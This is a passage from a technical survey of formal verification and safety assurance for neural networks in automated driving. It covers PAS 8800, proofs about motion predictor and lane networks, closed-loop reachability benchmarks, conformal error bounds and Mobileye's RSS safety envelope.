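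### How machine learning reaches an ASIL

Hawkins assigns no ASIL to the stop sign requirements. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objects in *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) that PAS 8800 itself does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL, which makes it hard for developers to meet the existing safety standards.

Two employees, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, propose adding three phases to development: preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Developers use prescribed test methods to check that the output of each phase has the required properties, such as robustness, interpretability and the ability to handle uncertainty. The more effective the methods, the higher the ASIL. The idea comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 builds. IEC 61508 gives methods a value for their "rigor". CARIAD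 reports that Volkswagen teams already use the concept and quotes two satisfied engineers, but it does not publish the values or any measured effect on safety. It also does not say whether a proof would receive a higher value than a test.

The introduction to PAS 8800 implies a reason not to include a table that converts methods into an ASIL. If ISO is right that nobody can write detailed requirements for all uses of AI, such a table would be unreliable, because a team could apply every recommended method to a stop sign detector and still have trained it on the wrong signs. An ASIL also comes from hazard analysis, which is outside the document's scope. Priyadershi describes safety standards in general as stating required outcomes without prescribing methods.

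This reply explains why there is no table, but it doesn't help a team decide when it has enough evidence. ISO 26262 grades methods by ASIL, which gives engineers a common minimum for conventional software. With project-specific arguments, one supplier might prove robustness to fog for a detector rated ASIL D, while another tests a few hundred images and calls that sufficient. An assessor would have to compare the two arguments without a common scale. CARIAD's proposal would supply one, but teams might then choose methods for their score. That risk is real for neural network proofs, because a narrow robustness proof is very rigorous but may have little relevance to real driving.

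Other approaches try to avoid assigning the high ASIL to the network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. Developers would generate the monitor from a formal specification and verify it to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 permits this kind of split, called ASIL decomposition, between sufficiently independent elements. But if the monitor carries ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B requirements, so CARIAD's question still applies at that level. To reduce the network to ordinary quality management, the monitor would have to carry ASIL D alone.

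### Related documents and the planned revision

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries. The report classifies AI by its task and by how well existing safety standards apply to the technology. Existing standards apply fully to Class I, and ISO's example is AI technology for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from TR 5469, including safety properties and redundant architectures, but does not explicitly use its classes. Writing about automotive cameras, Pavlitska and colleagues report that TR 5469 defines six properties: specifiability, generalization, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence.

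Some neural networks in vehicles are much easier to specify than a stop sign detector. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 to a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. This system has no complex sensors, so its developers do not apply ISO 21448. They first decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers unchanged, and assign the AI system and its trained model to PAS 8800. Inputs such as battery voltage have known ranges, so engineers could state a global property in the sense of ISO/IEC 24029-2.

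ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and is one of the documents to which ISO leaves hazard analysis. Its Annex B applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites TS 5083 as a 2025 publication, so a team working on an automated car can now consult it alongside PAS 8800.

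ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two projects that would have replaced it with a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a new series of full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave the details for machine learning to later parts. Any specific guidance ISO writes on neural network proofs would belong in one of those later parts.

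## Proofs for a highway motion predictor and a lane perception network

PAS 8800 leaves developers to argue why a proof belongs in a safety case. Researchers at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute in Munich, had attempted such an argument seven years earlier in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017). They proposed changes to certification practice and tried them on a network that suggests highway manoeuvres. The first author, Chih-Hong Cheng, later co-wrote the machine-checked argument about enlarged pedestrian boxes. In 2019, he and other colleagues studied a lane perception network that uses camera images, and found it hardest to specify what to prove.

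### Three demands of certification

Cheng and colleagues started from three things that certification of conventional software is meant to establish, and asked what would serve the same purpose for a neural network:

| Demand | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand the implementation | Trace each requirement to code | Also trace individual neurons to the features that activate them |
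| The implementation is correct | Test until a coverage criterion is met | Drop the coverage criterion and prove safety properties |
| The specification is valid | Prototypes, design analysis, acceptance tests | Also validate the training data as a new kind of specification |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the criterion the researchers had in mind, requires tests to exercise the decisions in a program. If every neuron applies the smooth function tan⁻¹, the network contains no decisions and a single test achieves full coverage. With ReLUs, every neuron is a decision, and 100 of them can combine in up to 2¹⁰⁰ ways. The researchers turned to proofs because the criterion is therefore either trivial or infeasible to meet.

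Their answer to the first demand worked less well. They report that existing techniques for relating neurons to features achieved understandability only in part.

### The motion predictor

The predictor has 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, each combining a sideways velocity with a forward acceleration. The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves.

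The safety property concerns a vehicle on the car's left. Whenever there is one, the predictor must never suggest a large velocity to the left. In the notation x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, the set X contains the inputs that describe a vehicle on the left, and Y contains the outputs whose mean leftward velocity stays below a threshold. (The abstract gives the mirror image, with a vehicle on the right, but the published results cover only the left.)

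Every quantity in this formula has a physical meaning, so an engineer can trace the property to a goal such as "do not move into an occupied lane" and discuss the threshold in metres per second. The property also applies to all traffic situations in X, unlike a certificate for the neighbourhood of one recorded situation.

To prove the property, the researchers translated the network into mixed-integer linear constraints, which are linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the translation. For a ReLU with incoming value z and output x, they add an unknown b that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as any value z or −z can take:

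x ≥ 0, x ≥ z

x ≤ bM, x ≤ z + (1 − b)M

z ≤ bM, z ≥ −(1 − b)M

The first two lines force x to equal z if b is 1, and to equal 0 if b is 0. The last line makes b match the sign of z, so the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly.

The solver begins by allowing b to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy to solve but the bounds on x loose. At z = 0 and b = ½, the inequalities let x rise to M/2. For a z between −1 and 1, M can be 1, which gives the same slack of 0.5 as linear bounds, whereas M = 10 gives a slack of 5. Cheng and colleagues therefore use interval bounds to find a small M for each neuron. If those bounds show that z never changes sign, b is unnecessary. These and other refinements made the solver about a hundred times faster than a plain encoding.

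The solver then splits the problem on the remaining values of b and searches for the highest leftward velocity anywhere in X. The result is the network's worst case, apart from any rounding by the solver.

### Six networks trained on the same data

Cheng and colleagues trained several predictors on the same data and ran the analysis on a 12-core cloud machine. They do not define labels such as 4×10, which most likely means four hidden layers of ten neurons each.

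| Network | Highest mean leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4×20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4×25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4×40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4×50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4×60 | no maximum found before the time limit | – |
| 4×60 | proved never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

The researchers had first checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous move. The networks' worst cases still differed by a factor of more than four, and the researchers were somewhat surprised that not all the networks could guarantee the property. The study's best argument for a proof is that clean data did not make a network safe, and a test set drawn from the same recordings might well have missed the difference.

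The study does not define a "large" velocity. Suppose two cars in neighbouring lanes are 1.5 m apart. At 0.47 m/s, the gap closes in about three seconds, which may leave time for another system or the driver to react. At 2.11 m/s, it closes in 0.7 seconds, and at 3 m/s, the bound proved for the largest network, it closes in half a second. That last proof is correct but gives little assurance of safety. Engineers preparing a safety case would need to derive the threshold from the vehicle's reaction time before running the solver.

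The property also limits only the mean. If the predictor outputs a mean of 0.6 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, about 8% of the probability still lies above 2 m/s. Whether this matters depends on how the receiving software uses the distribution to choose an action.

The proof also does not cover errors in the predictor's inputs. The predictor relies on other software to detect surrounding vehicles. If that software misses a motorcycle on the left, the inputs describe an empty lane, and the property permits a fast move into it. The proof covers only one suggestion at a time. Covering the motion that follows requires a closed-loop proof.

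### A toolkit and its missing specifications

The fortiss group put its methods into an open-source toolbox. The paper *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents the toolbox with a GSN diagram that divides the goal of a correctly functioning network into data preparation, training, testing and operation. Formal verification supports a goal under testing, assuming the domain knowledge can be specified formally.

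Cheng and colleagues use a network for adaptive cruise control as their example of verification. Other software draws boxes around the vehicles ahead and finds the lane, and the network chooses which vehicle to follow. It has a fixed number of input slots, up to ten, and some may be empty. The network must not choose an empty slot, such as slot 9 or 10 when eight vehicles are in view. The input and output conditions are both easy to write as linear constraints, and the kit needs only a few lines of code to check them. They show the code but no result. A network that always outputs "no target vehicle" would pass this check, but a car that relied on it would not slow down for vehicles ahead.

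The rest of the kit measures what a proof leaves out. One metric checks whether a dataset covers every pair of conditions, such as night with a wet surface. Five categories of condition give 72 full combinations but only 57 pairs, and six photographs of a German motorway covered 32 of those pairs. Another metric measures how much confidence the network loses when noise, fog or snow is added to images.

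*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes two later uses of the kit outside cars, in a classifier for retinal images and a system that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Both projects skipped the kit's formal reasoning because the developers did not understand their network's internal features well enough to write the risk properties that the verifier requires. They used the coverage and noise measurements instead, which helped them shrink the retinal network by 74% and choose a tunnel network that tolerates camera noise.

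### Attaching a property to an inner layer

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a camera network from Audi. The network turns an image directly into an orientation and a waypoint, the next point to drive towards. It serves as a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system. The researchers wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

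The second half of the statement is a simple inequality on the output, but the first half faces the grounding problem because no formula defines a bend in terms of pixels. Without the first half, every pixel could take any value, and the verifier always found counterexamples. Experts rejected these because they were images without texture that no camera on a road would record. The network was also too large, since such networks can have millions of neurons.

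Their solution to both problems was to work on a layer near the output. People label images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right. The researchers then train a small extra network, the characterizer, to predict this label from the values v in that layer. If h is the characterizer and g stands for the remaining layers of Audi's network, the property becomes

v ∈ S and h(v) = 1 ⇒ g(v) is not a strong left turn

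where S is a set of possible layer values. The characterizer and the rest of the network read the same v, so the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers. This loses no soundness as long as S contains the values that every image produces.

A set S guaranteed to contain all those values was too broad, because it also allows for images without texture. The researchers therefore took the values from recordings of a stretch of the A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. For each neuron in the layer, they noted the lowest and highest value, for example −0.1 and 0.6.

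Even these ranges were often too wide, so in some cases they also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 in the data. If the steering output is the first minus the second, the ranges alone allow any output from −1 to 1, while the recorded difference limits it to between −0.1 and 0.1.

### Why the proof needs a monitor

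New images may produce neuron values outside the recorded bounds. If a neuron's recorded maximum is 0.6 and a new image produces a value of 0.8, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues therefore make the proof conditional on a runtime monitor, a program in the car that compares the layer's values with the recorded bounds for every image and raises a warning when one falls outside. The assumption about S holds while the values stay within the bounds.

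The monitor thus becomes part of the safety argument. It is conventional code with a complete specification, so engineers can verify it under Part 6 of ISO 26262 with ordinary tools. They also have to specify what the car does after a warning.

False alarms are a practical difficulty. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020), who had moved to the car parts supplier DENSO, tested monitors on a laboratory track. At best, the monitor raised false alarms for 0.62% of inputs, or one every 16 seconds at ten images per second. Cheng then used a verifier's bounds to build the monitor. For each training image, he calculated the range of neuron values that small disturbances could cause and widened the monitor's bounds to include it. False alarms fell to 0.125%, or one every 80 seconds, while the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice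 on the track about as often as before.

Wider bounds make the proof harder, since it then has to hold for a larger set S. Cheng also found monitors that never raised a false alarm but seldom raised any warning.

The same kit also contains a monitor that records which neurons are on and off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) defines a "comfort zone" for each class as the patterns from correctly classified training images, plus patterns that differ from them in only a few neurons.

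### What a learned specification costs

With this set-up, Cheng and colleagues conditionally proved that Audi's network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in the same bend, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. A car that goes straight in a bend leaves its lane, so the unproved property matters at least as much as the proved one.

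Both statements also depend on the characterizer. The basic argument assumes that it recognizes right-hand bends perfectly in all images, not just the training data. The researchers admit that it may not, and offer a statistical version of the argument. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a strong right bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaved safely on the training images that the characterizer got wrong.

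This number can be misleadingly high when few images show such a bend. If 10% of images show one and the characterizer misses 5% of those bends, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%. If only 1% of images show one, the probability rises to 99.95% with the same characterizer. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate among bends, and for evidence that the images used to measure it resemble those the network will see on the road.

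Reading the property from the network under examination has a further weakness. Suppose spray on the lens hides a bend, and the early layers produce values typical of a straight road. The characterizer detects no bend, so the proof does not apply, and the monitor raises no alarm because the values are familiar. The network then outputs a suggestion to go straight on, even though every part of the argument still holds formally.

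Some properties could not be stated this way. A characterizer trained to recognize vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a network discards information its output does not need, so the late layers no longer contain information about neighbouring traffic. The motion predictor's property also concerned a vehicle in the next lane, but there the vehicle was a named input, so the property could refer to it without a trained characterizer.

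### Later attempts

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) train an independent "specification network" to recognize, say, stop signs, and then check that the driving network decelerates whenever the specification network reports one. They advise using different training data, and preferably a different architecture, so that the networks don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference specification networks. This approach would reduce the problem of the spray on the lens, though the proof still doesn't cover signs that both networks miss. The verifier also has to analyse two networks instead of the last layers of one.

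Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use one network to compress images from a driving simulator into a short list of numbers and another to reconstruct images from the list. For example, they mark out a region of these numbers that corresponds to left turns and use α,β-CROWN to check that the controller steers left for every image reconstructed from that region. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes writing properties in everyday concepts and using CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to give them a meaning. The quality of the specification therefore depends on how well CLIP relates the words to the images.

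Cheng's later work went in two directions. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) builds the proof into training and needs no characterizer. The network learns to keep its estimate of the lane centre within a tolerance of the label, even when its internal values change by up to a set amount. The labels become the specification, and they are imprecise too. In a quick trial, two attempts to label the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels.

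Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse parts of an old proof when a change means that a property must be proved again. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. Because of the limits of the available tools, they verified only the layers after the convolutional ones that process the image. When the monitor detected values outside the recorded bounds, they widened the bounds and had to prove the property again, but they could reuse the old bounds on later layers. In one of their examples, the old proof holds as long as a neuron's value does not exceed 12. After the inputs widen, interval bounds give 12.4, which is too high, but an exact calculation over two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies. On the model car, rechecking after such a change took between 0.16% and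 5.3% of the original time. A manufacturer that updates its networks regularly would need rechecking to be about this fast.

According to Cheng and colleagues, a proprietary version of nn-dependability-kit helped improve a component that Audi developed for level 3 driving on highways. They do not name any property proved about that component or publish a proof. The 2019 results concern the standby network and come from what the researchers call a preliminary evaluation. A safety engineer therefore cannot cite either paper for a proof about a production function.

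## Reachability proofs for cruise control and a model racing car

The fortiss proof about the motion predictor covers one suggestion at a time. A collision takes several seconds to develop, and in that time each network output changes the inputs that follow. Closed-loop verification covers how the network, vehicle and surroundings interact over a period of time.

### One control period at a time

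The verifier starts from a set of states, such as all the positions and speeds a car may have when a manoeuvre begins. It bounds the network's output over this set, much as it would for a network alone. It then uses these bounds and the equations of the car's motion to compute a new set, which contains every state the car could be in after one control period, the time between two outputs of the network. It also bounds the states the car could pass through during that period. If none of these states is unsafe, the verifier repeats the calculation from the new set until it reaches the end of the chosen time span, called the horizon.

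Suppose a network is meant to keep a car at 30 m/s. Every half second it outputs an acceleration a = 30 − v, where v is the current speed, and the car starts at between 29 and 31 m/s. With interval bounds, a lies between −1 and 1 m/s². The speed half a second later is v + 0.5a, so its bounds are 28.5 and 31.5 m/s. The next step gives 27.75 to 32.25 m/s, and the range keeps growing by half at each step. If speeds above 33 m/s are unsafe, the verifier cannot prove the car safe at the third step.

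The real car's speed range shrinks. Its new speed is v + 0.5(30 − v) = 15 + 0.5v, which lies between 29.5 and 30.5 m/s, and the range halves at every step. The interval bounds are too wide because they combine the highest speed with the strongest acceleration, although the network brakes at that speed. Interval bounds were also too wide on the small braking network, but in a closed loop the error accumulates because each step starts from the inflated result of the one before.

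Verifiers reduce this growth by carrying formulas through the loop. They commonly use Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the remaining error. In the example, the polynomial 15 + 0.5v is exact. For a real network and a real car, the polynomial is an approximation, so the error interval always has some width and tends to grow with every step. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps, but each piece needs a separate calculation.

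*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural network controllers in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. One problem concerns a drone that may start up to 0.4 m from its reference position in each direction. JuliaReach could prove that the drone settles at the right height only after its developers made the starting ranges a hundredth as wide. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, proved it for the full starting ranges, but had to split them into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds. Simulations had suggested that the controller worked, so JuliaReach's failure was a limit of the tool and not a sign of danger.

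### The cruise control benchmark

The competition's adaptive cruise control problem is the one closest to a road car. A network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Ten times a second, it outputs an acceleration. The starting ranges are:

| Quantity | Range at the start |
|---|---|
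| Position of the car ahead | 90 to 110 m |
| Speed of the car ahead | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Own position | 10 to 11 m |
| Own speed | 30 to 30.2 m/s |

The gap is therefore between 79 and 100 m. The car ahead then slows down with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap D has to satisfy

D ≥ 10 + 1.4v

where v is the car's own speed. At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 m, so the rule is much stricter than merely avoiding a collision.

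All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property on the same hardware. CORA took 3.2 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9, JuliaReach 0.5 and immrax 0.12. However, immrax solved a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network's output changes continuously. The other tools hold each output constant for 0.1 seconds, as software in a car would. This difference can reverse a result. On a pendulum problem, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved the property.

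Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) set the same problem with identical numbers in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and Sasaki and colleagues report that results for the returning tools have hardly changed since then. They describe the competition's networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and suggest harder problems.

### From the benchmark to a safety goal

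An engineer could write "keep at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel from the car ahead" into a safety case almost unchanged, because its quantities all have physical meanings, like those in the motion predictor's property. The proof falls short of a safety goal because of the situation the benchmark describes.

The five-second horizon is the most serious limit. From the worst starting values, if the car behind holds 30.2 m/s, the gap shrinks from 79 to 67 m in five seconds while the car ahead slows to about 23 m/s. The rule requires only 52 m at that point, so a controller that never brakes would pass, even though it would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds. The proof does exclude some bad networks, such as one that steadily requests 1 m/s² of acceleration, which would break the rule just before the five seconds end. But it is no evidence that the car slows down when it has to, which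 is what a goal about insufficient braking is meant to ensure.

The benchmark covers only one behaviour of the car ahead, and it is a gentle one. If that car braked at 8 m/s², as in an emergency stop, a follower that held its speed would break the rule after about 3.3 seconds, so a five-second proof would provide evidence about the follower's braking. Other drivers also cut in, or brake, accelerate and brake again. A verifier can handle such variety by letting the other car's acceleration take any value in a range at every step, but the reachable sets then grow faster. The benchmark's car also always starts with at least 26 m more than the required gap, whereas a car on a busy motorway spends much of its time close to that gap.

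The car model assumes that the car always delivers the requested acceleration after a short lag, whether the road is wet or dry. The model also gives the network the exact distance and speeds, so this proof, like the one about the motion predictor, does not cover sensing errors.

### A racing car between four walls

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) included the sensor in the proof and then used the verified networks to drive a real vehicle. The vehicle was the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a LiDAR that measures distances along 1,081 rays. The network turns these distances directly into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

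To calculate what the LiDAR would measure, the researchers assumed a track of straight hallways with right-angled turns. A ray's length is then the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle. This formula makes verification hard because it can turn a small uncertainty about the car's heading into a large one about the network's inputs. With a wall 1 m away, turning a ray from 0 to 1 degree changes its length by less than a millimetre, but turning it from 75 to 76 degrees changes it by 27 cm. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases.

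The property was that the car stays more than 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the first corner and reach the middle of the next hallway. The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the first hallway. The verifier, Verisig, first cut this strip into 0.5 cm slices and tried thinner ones when the reachable sets grew too large.

The researchers trained twelve networks that read 21 rays, half with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and half with a newer one, TD3. Verisig proved seven of them safe. A single slice took between one and two and a half hours on average. Verisig spent about a tenth of that time on the network and the rest on the models of the car and the walls. With 41 rays, Verisig nearly proved one network safe, but two of its 100 slices did not finish within 24 hours. Verisig could not verify any network that reads 61 rays, let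 alone the full scan.

### Crashes after a proof

Each of the twelve networks then steered the real car for ten runs in a hallway with the modelled dimensions and reflective surfaces covered, and for ten more with the surfaces uncovered:

| Training algorithm and neurons per layer | Networks proved safe | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
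| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Reflections caused most of the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR receives no echo and registers no obstacle. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later study that uses the same car, describes the result as apparent gaps in the surroundings. If a gap appears in a wall, the network may steer into the wall. The formula for the length of a ray has no term for reflection, so these crashes are compatible with the proofs. Because nothing in the car is broken, the reflection is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and the LiDAR's response to it is a functional insufficiency.

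With the surfaces covered, the seven proved networks finished 64 of 70 runs without a crash (91%), and the other five finished 45 of 50 (90%). The model appears to describe the covered hallway fairly well, but having a proof made no visible difference there. These results support a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving once the surfaces are covered. With the surfaces uncovered, two of the proved networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs.

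The effort a proof required was more informative. Verisig needed only the widest slices to verify five TD3 networks, and these finished 45 of 50 runs in the uncovered hallway. The six DDPG networks, which needed thinner slices or could not be verified, finished only 22 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues plausibly suggest that a network whose output jumps when its input changes slightly makes the reachable sets grow quickly and also reacts badly to a missing ray. But the two groups were also trained differently, so the experiment cannot separate this explanation from other effects of training.

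The researchers reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays around the corner. One verified DDPG network then completed only 24% of its runs safely, compared with 75% and 83% for two verified TD3 networks. The researchers tried and failed to train a network that tolerates such gaps.

### Measuring the error instead of modelling the sensor

Nobody can write a formula for every reflection in a building or every wet road sign. More recent work treats the sensor and the perception network as a black box that outputs an estimate, such as the car's distance from its planned path, and gives the verifier only a bound on the estimate's error. Researchers can't prove a worst case for that error, so they estimate the bound from recorded runs.

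*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) obtains the bound by conformal prediction. The basic version sorts N measured errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. A new error from the same source is no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 errors and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

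Errors within one drive are not independent, since a LiDAR that gives bad readings in one scan will probably give them in the next. Geng and colleagues therefore count a whole drive as one sample and record its largest error. They divide the track into regions and calculate a bound for each, using the largest error from each drive in that region. The racing car's perception is poor near the corner and good in the straight hallway, so a single bound for the whole track would be needlessly loose in the hallway. They split the permitted 5% failure probability among the regions. By the union bound, the chance that at least one regional bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so all the bounds hold together for an entire drive with a probability of at least 95%.

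If nine regions share the allowed failure rate equally, each may fail in only 0.56% of drives. For a region that 1,000 drives pass through, the bound is then the 996th smallest error, so the few worst drives determine it. A search algorithm chooses the regions' borders and shares to keep the bounds small where the car spends most of its time and early in the drive, when an error has longest to grow. The search uses different drives from those used to calculate the bounds, because bounds calculated from the data that shaped the regions would be too optimistic.

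The rest of the calculation is ordinary reachability analysis. At each step, the verifier looks up the region and widens the estimate by that region's bound in both directions before passing it to the controller. If the reachable set crosses a border between regions, the verifier follows both cases.

For the racing car, a network and a filter estimate the car's position and heading relative to the planned path from 21 rays. The controller is a conventional rule that always steers fully left or fully right. The best result was a proof that the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The previous state of the art, which used bounds that vary with time instead of place, gave 20 cm, so the gain was small. The computed bounds covered about 97% of 2,000 test drives, above the required 95%. Most of these calculations took about 200 hours, mainly because the abrupt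 steering rule multiplies the number of cases. Merging similar cases more aggressively cut the time to 49 hours but reduced the proven distance to 9 cm.

### What the 95% refers to

The proofs about the cruise control and the first racing car show that, within their models, no permitted starting state leads to a violation. Geng and colleagues show instead that a drive stays inside the computed sets with a probability of at least 95%. The verifier proves that the car cannot leave the sets while the perception error stays within its bounds, so the only uncertainty is whether the error does stay within them. The remaining 5% is not a crash rate, because a car whose error exceeds the bounds may well stay clear of the wall.

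Even so, a 5% chance of failure in five seconds is high for a safety case, and lowering it takes far more data. The position (N + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. To allow one failure in a million drives, a developer would need a million recorded drives, or nine million with nine equal regions. The bound would then be the largest error recorded, so a single freak measurement could make the proof impossible.

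The probability also holds only for the distribution of drives used for calibration. On the racing track, these drives start in a 0.2 by 1 m box in one hallway and use one steering rule. A different rule would take the car through other places and give the LiDAR other views, so the developer would have to collect new drives. The drives also appear to be simulated. If so, the 95% does not cover shiny surfaces in a real building unless the simulation includes them. For a car on public roads, the drives would have to follow the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations that occur while the function is in use.

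In a second case study, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, Geng and colleagues added blur to the camera images and called this a distribution shift. The network had trained on sharp images, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives, so the bounds already took it into account. The bounds would not account for blur that appeared only after calibration.

### When the surroundings change

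Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address that case in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They divide the possible states into cells and use recorded runs to estimate how often perception places the car in each cell when it is in another. They keep a confidence interval for each estimate rather than a single number. For example, if the car is near an obstacle in 100 recorded frames and perception reports it as far away in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for this error rate is roughly 1% to 10%.

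The cells, the known steering rule and these intervals form an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the car moves between cells with probabilities known only within limits. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the lowest chance of a safe run that these limits allow. The result is a statement with two probabilities, such as "with 95% confidence in the data, at least 98% of runs are safe".

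Before using the system somewhere new, the developer records runs there and calculates the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. In the example, if all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, five errors in 100 frames at the new site would give a probability of about 94%, and twenty would give well under 1%. The claim that at least 98% of runs are safe stays the same, but the confidence in it falls with this probability. An assessor can therefore see how well the evidence applies to the new site, which a plain proof or a conformal bound does not show.

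However, the calculation measures how similar the new site is to the old one, not how safe the car is there. If perception at the new site made no errors in a thousand frames, its error rate would almost certainly lie below the old interval, and the confidence would fall sharply even though the car had become safer. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on the simulated hill climb, where it reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. Neither task resembles traffic, and a road scene would need far more cells.

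They also describe a related approach, perception contracts, which works in the opposite direction. Researchers calculate how accurate perception must be for the closed loop to remain safe, and that accuracy becomes the requirement on the network. Salay and colleagues had found no general method for deriving requirements on a perception component from requirements on the vehicle. A perception contract provides such a derivation for a car with a known controller and dynamics, and would let engineers justify a figure like the 50 cm tolerance on a pedestrian's position.

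The comparison with a new site requires runs in which the car's true position is known, so it takes place before release and cannot detect unexpected fog on a later drive. Safety in that fog depends on a mechanism in the vehicle that does not rely on the recorded error rates, such as a separate checker that limits speed and distance whatever the network outputs.

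## Verified safety envelopes around an unverified network

A developer can also leave the driving network unverified and put a small program, a checker, between it and the brakes. The checker compares each planned motion with a safety envelope, a set of conditions under which the car can provably still avoid a collision. If a condition fails, the checker overrides the network. Engineers can specify the checker completely and write it as conventional code. They can also retrain the network without redoing the proof, because the proof does not depend on what the network has learned.

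### A following distance with a proof

The best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by the driver assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases it on five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

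The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap d to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

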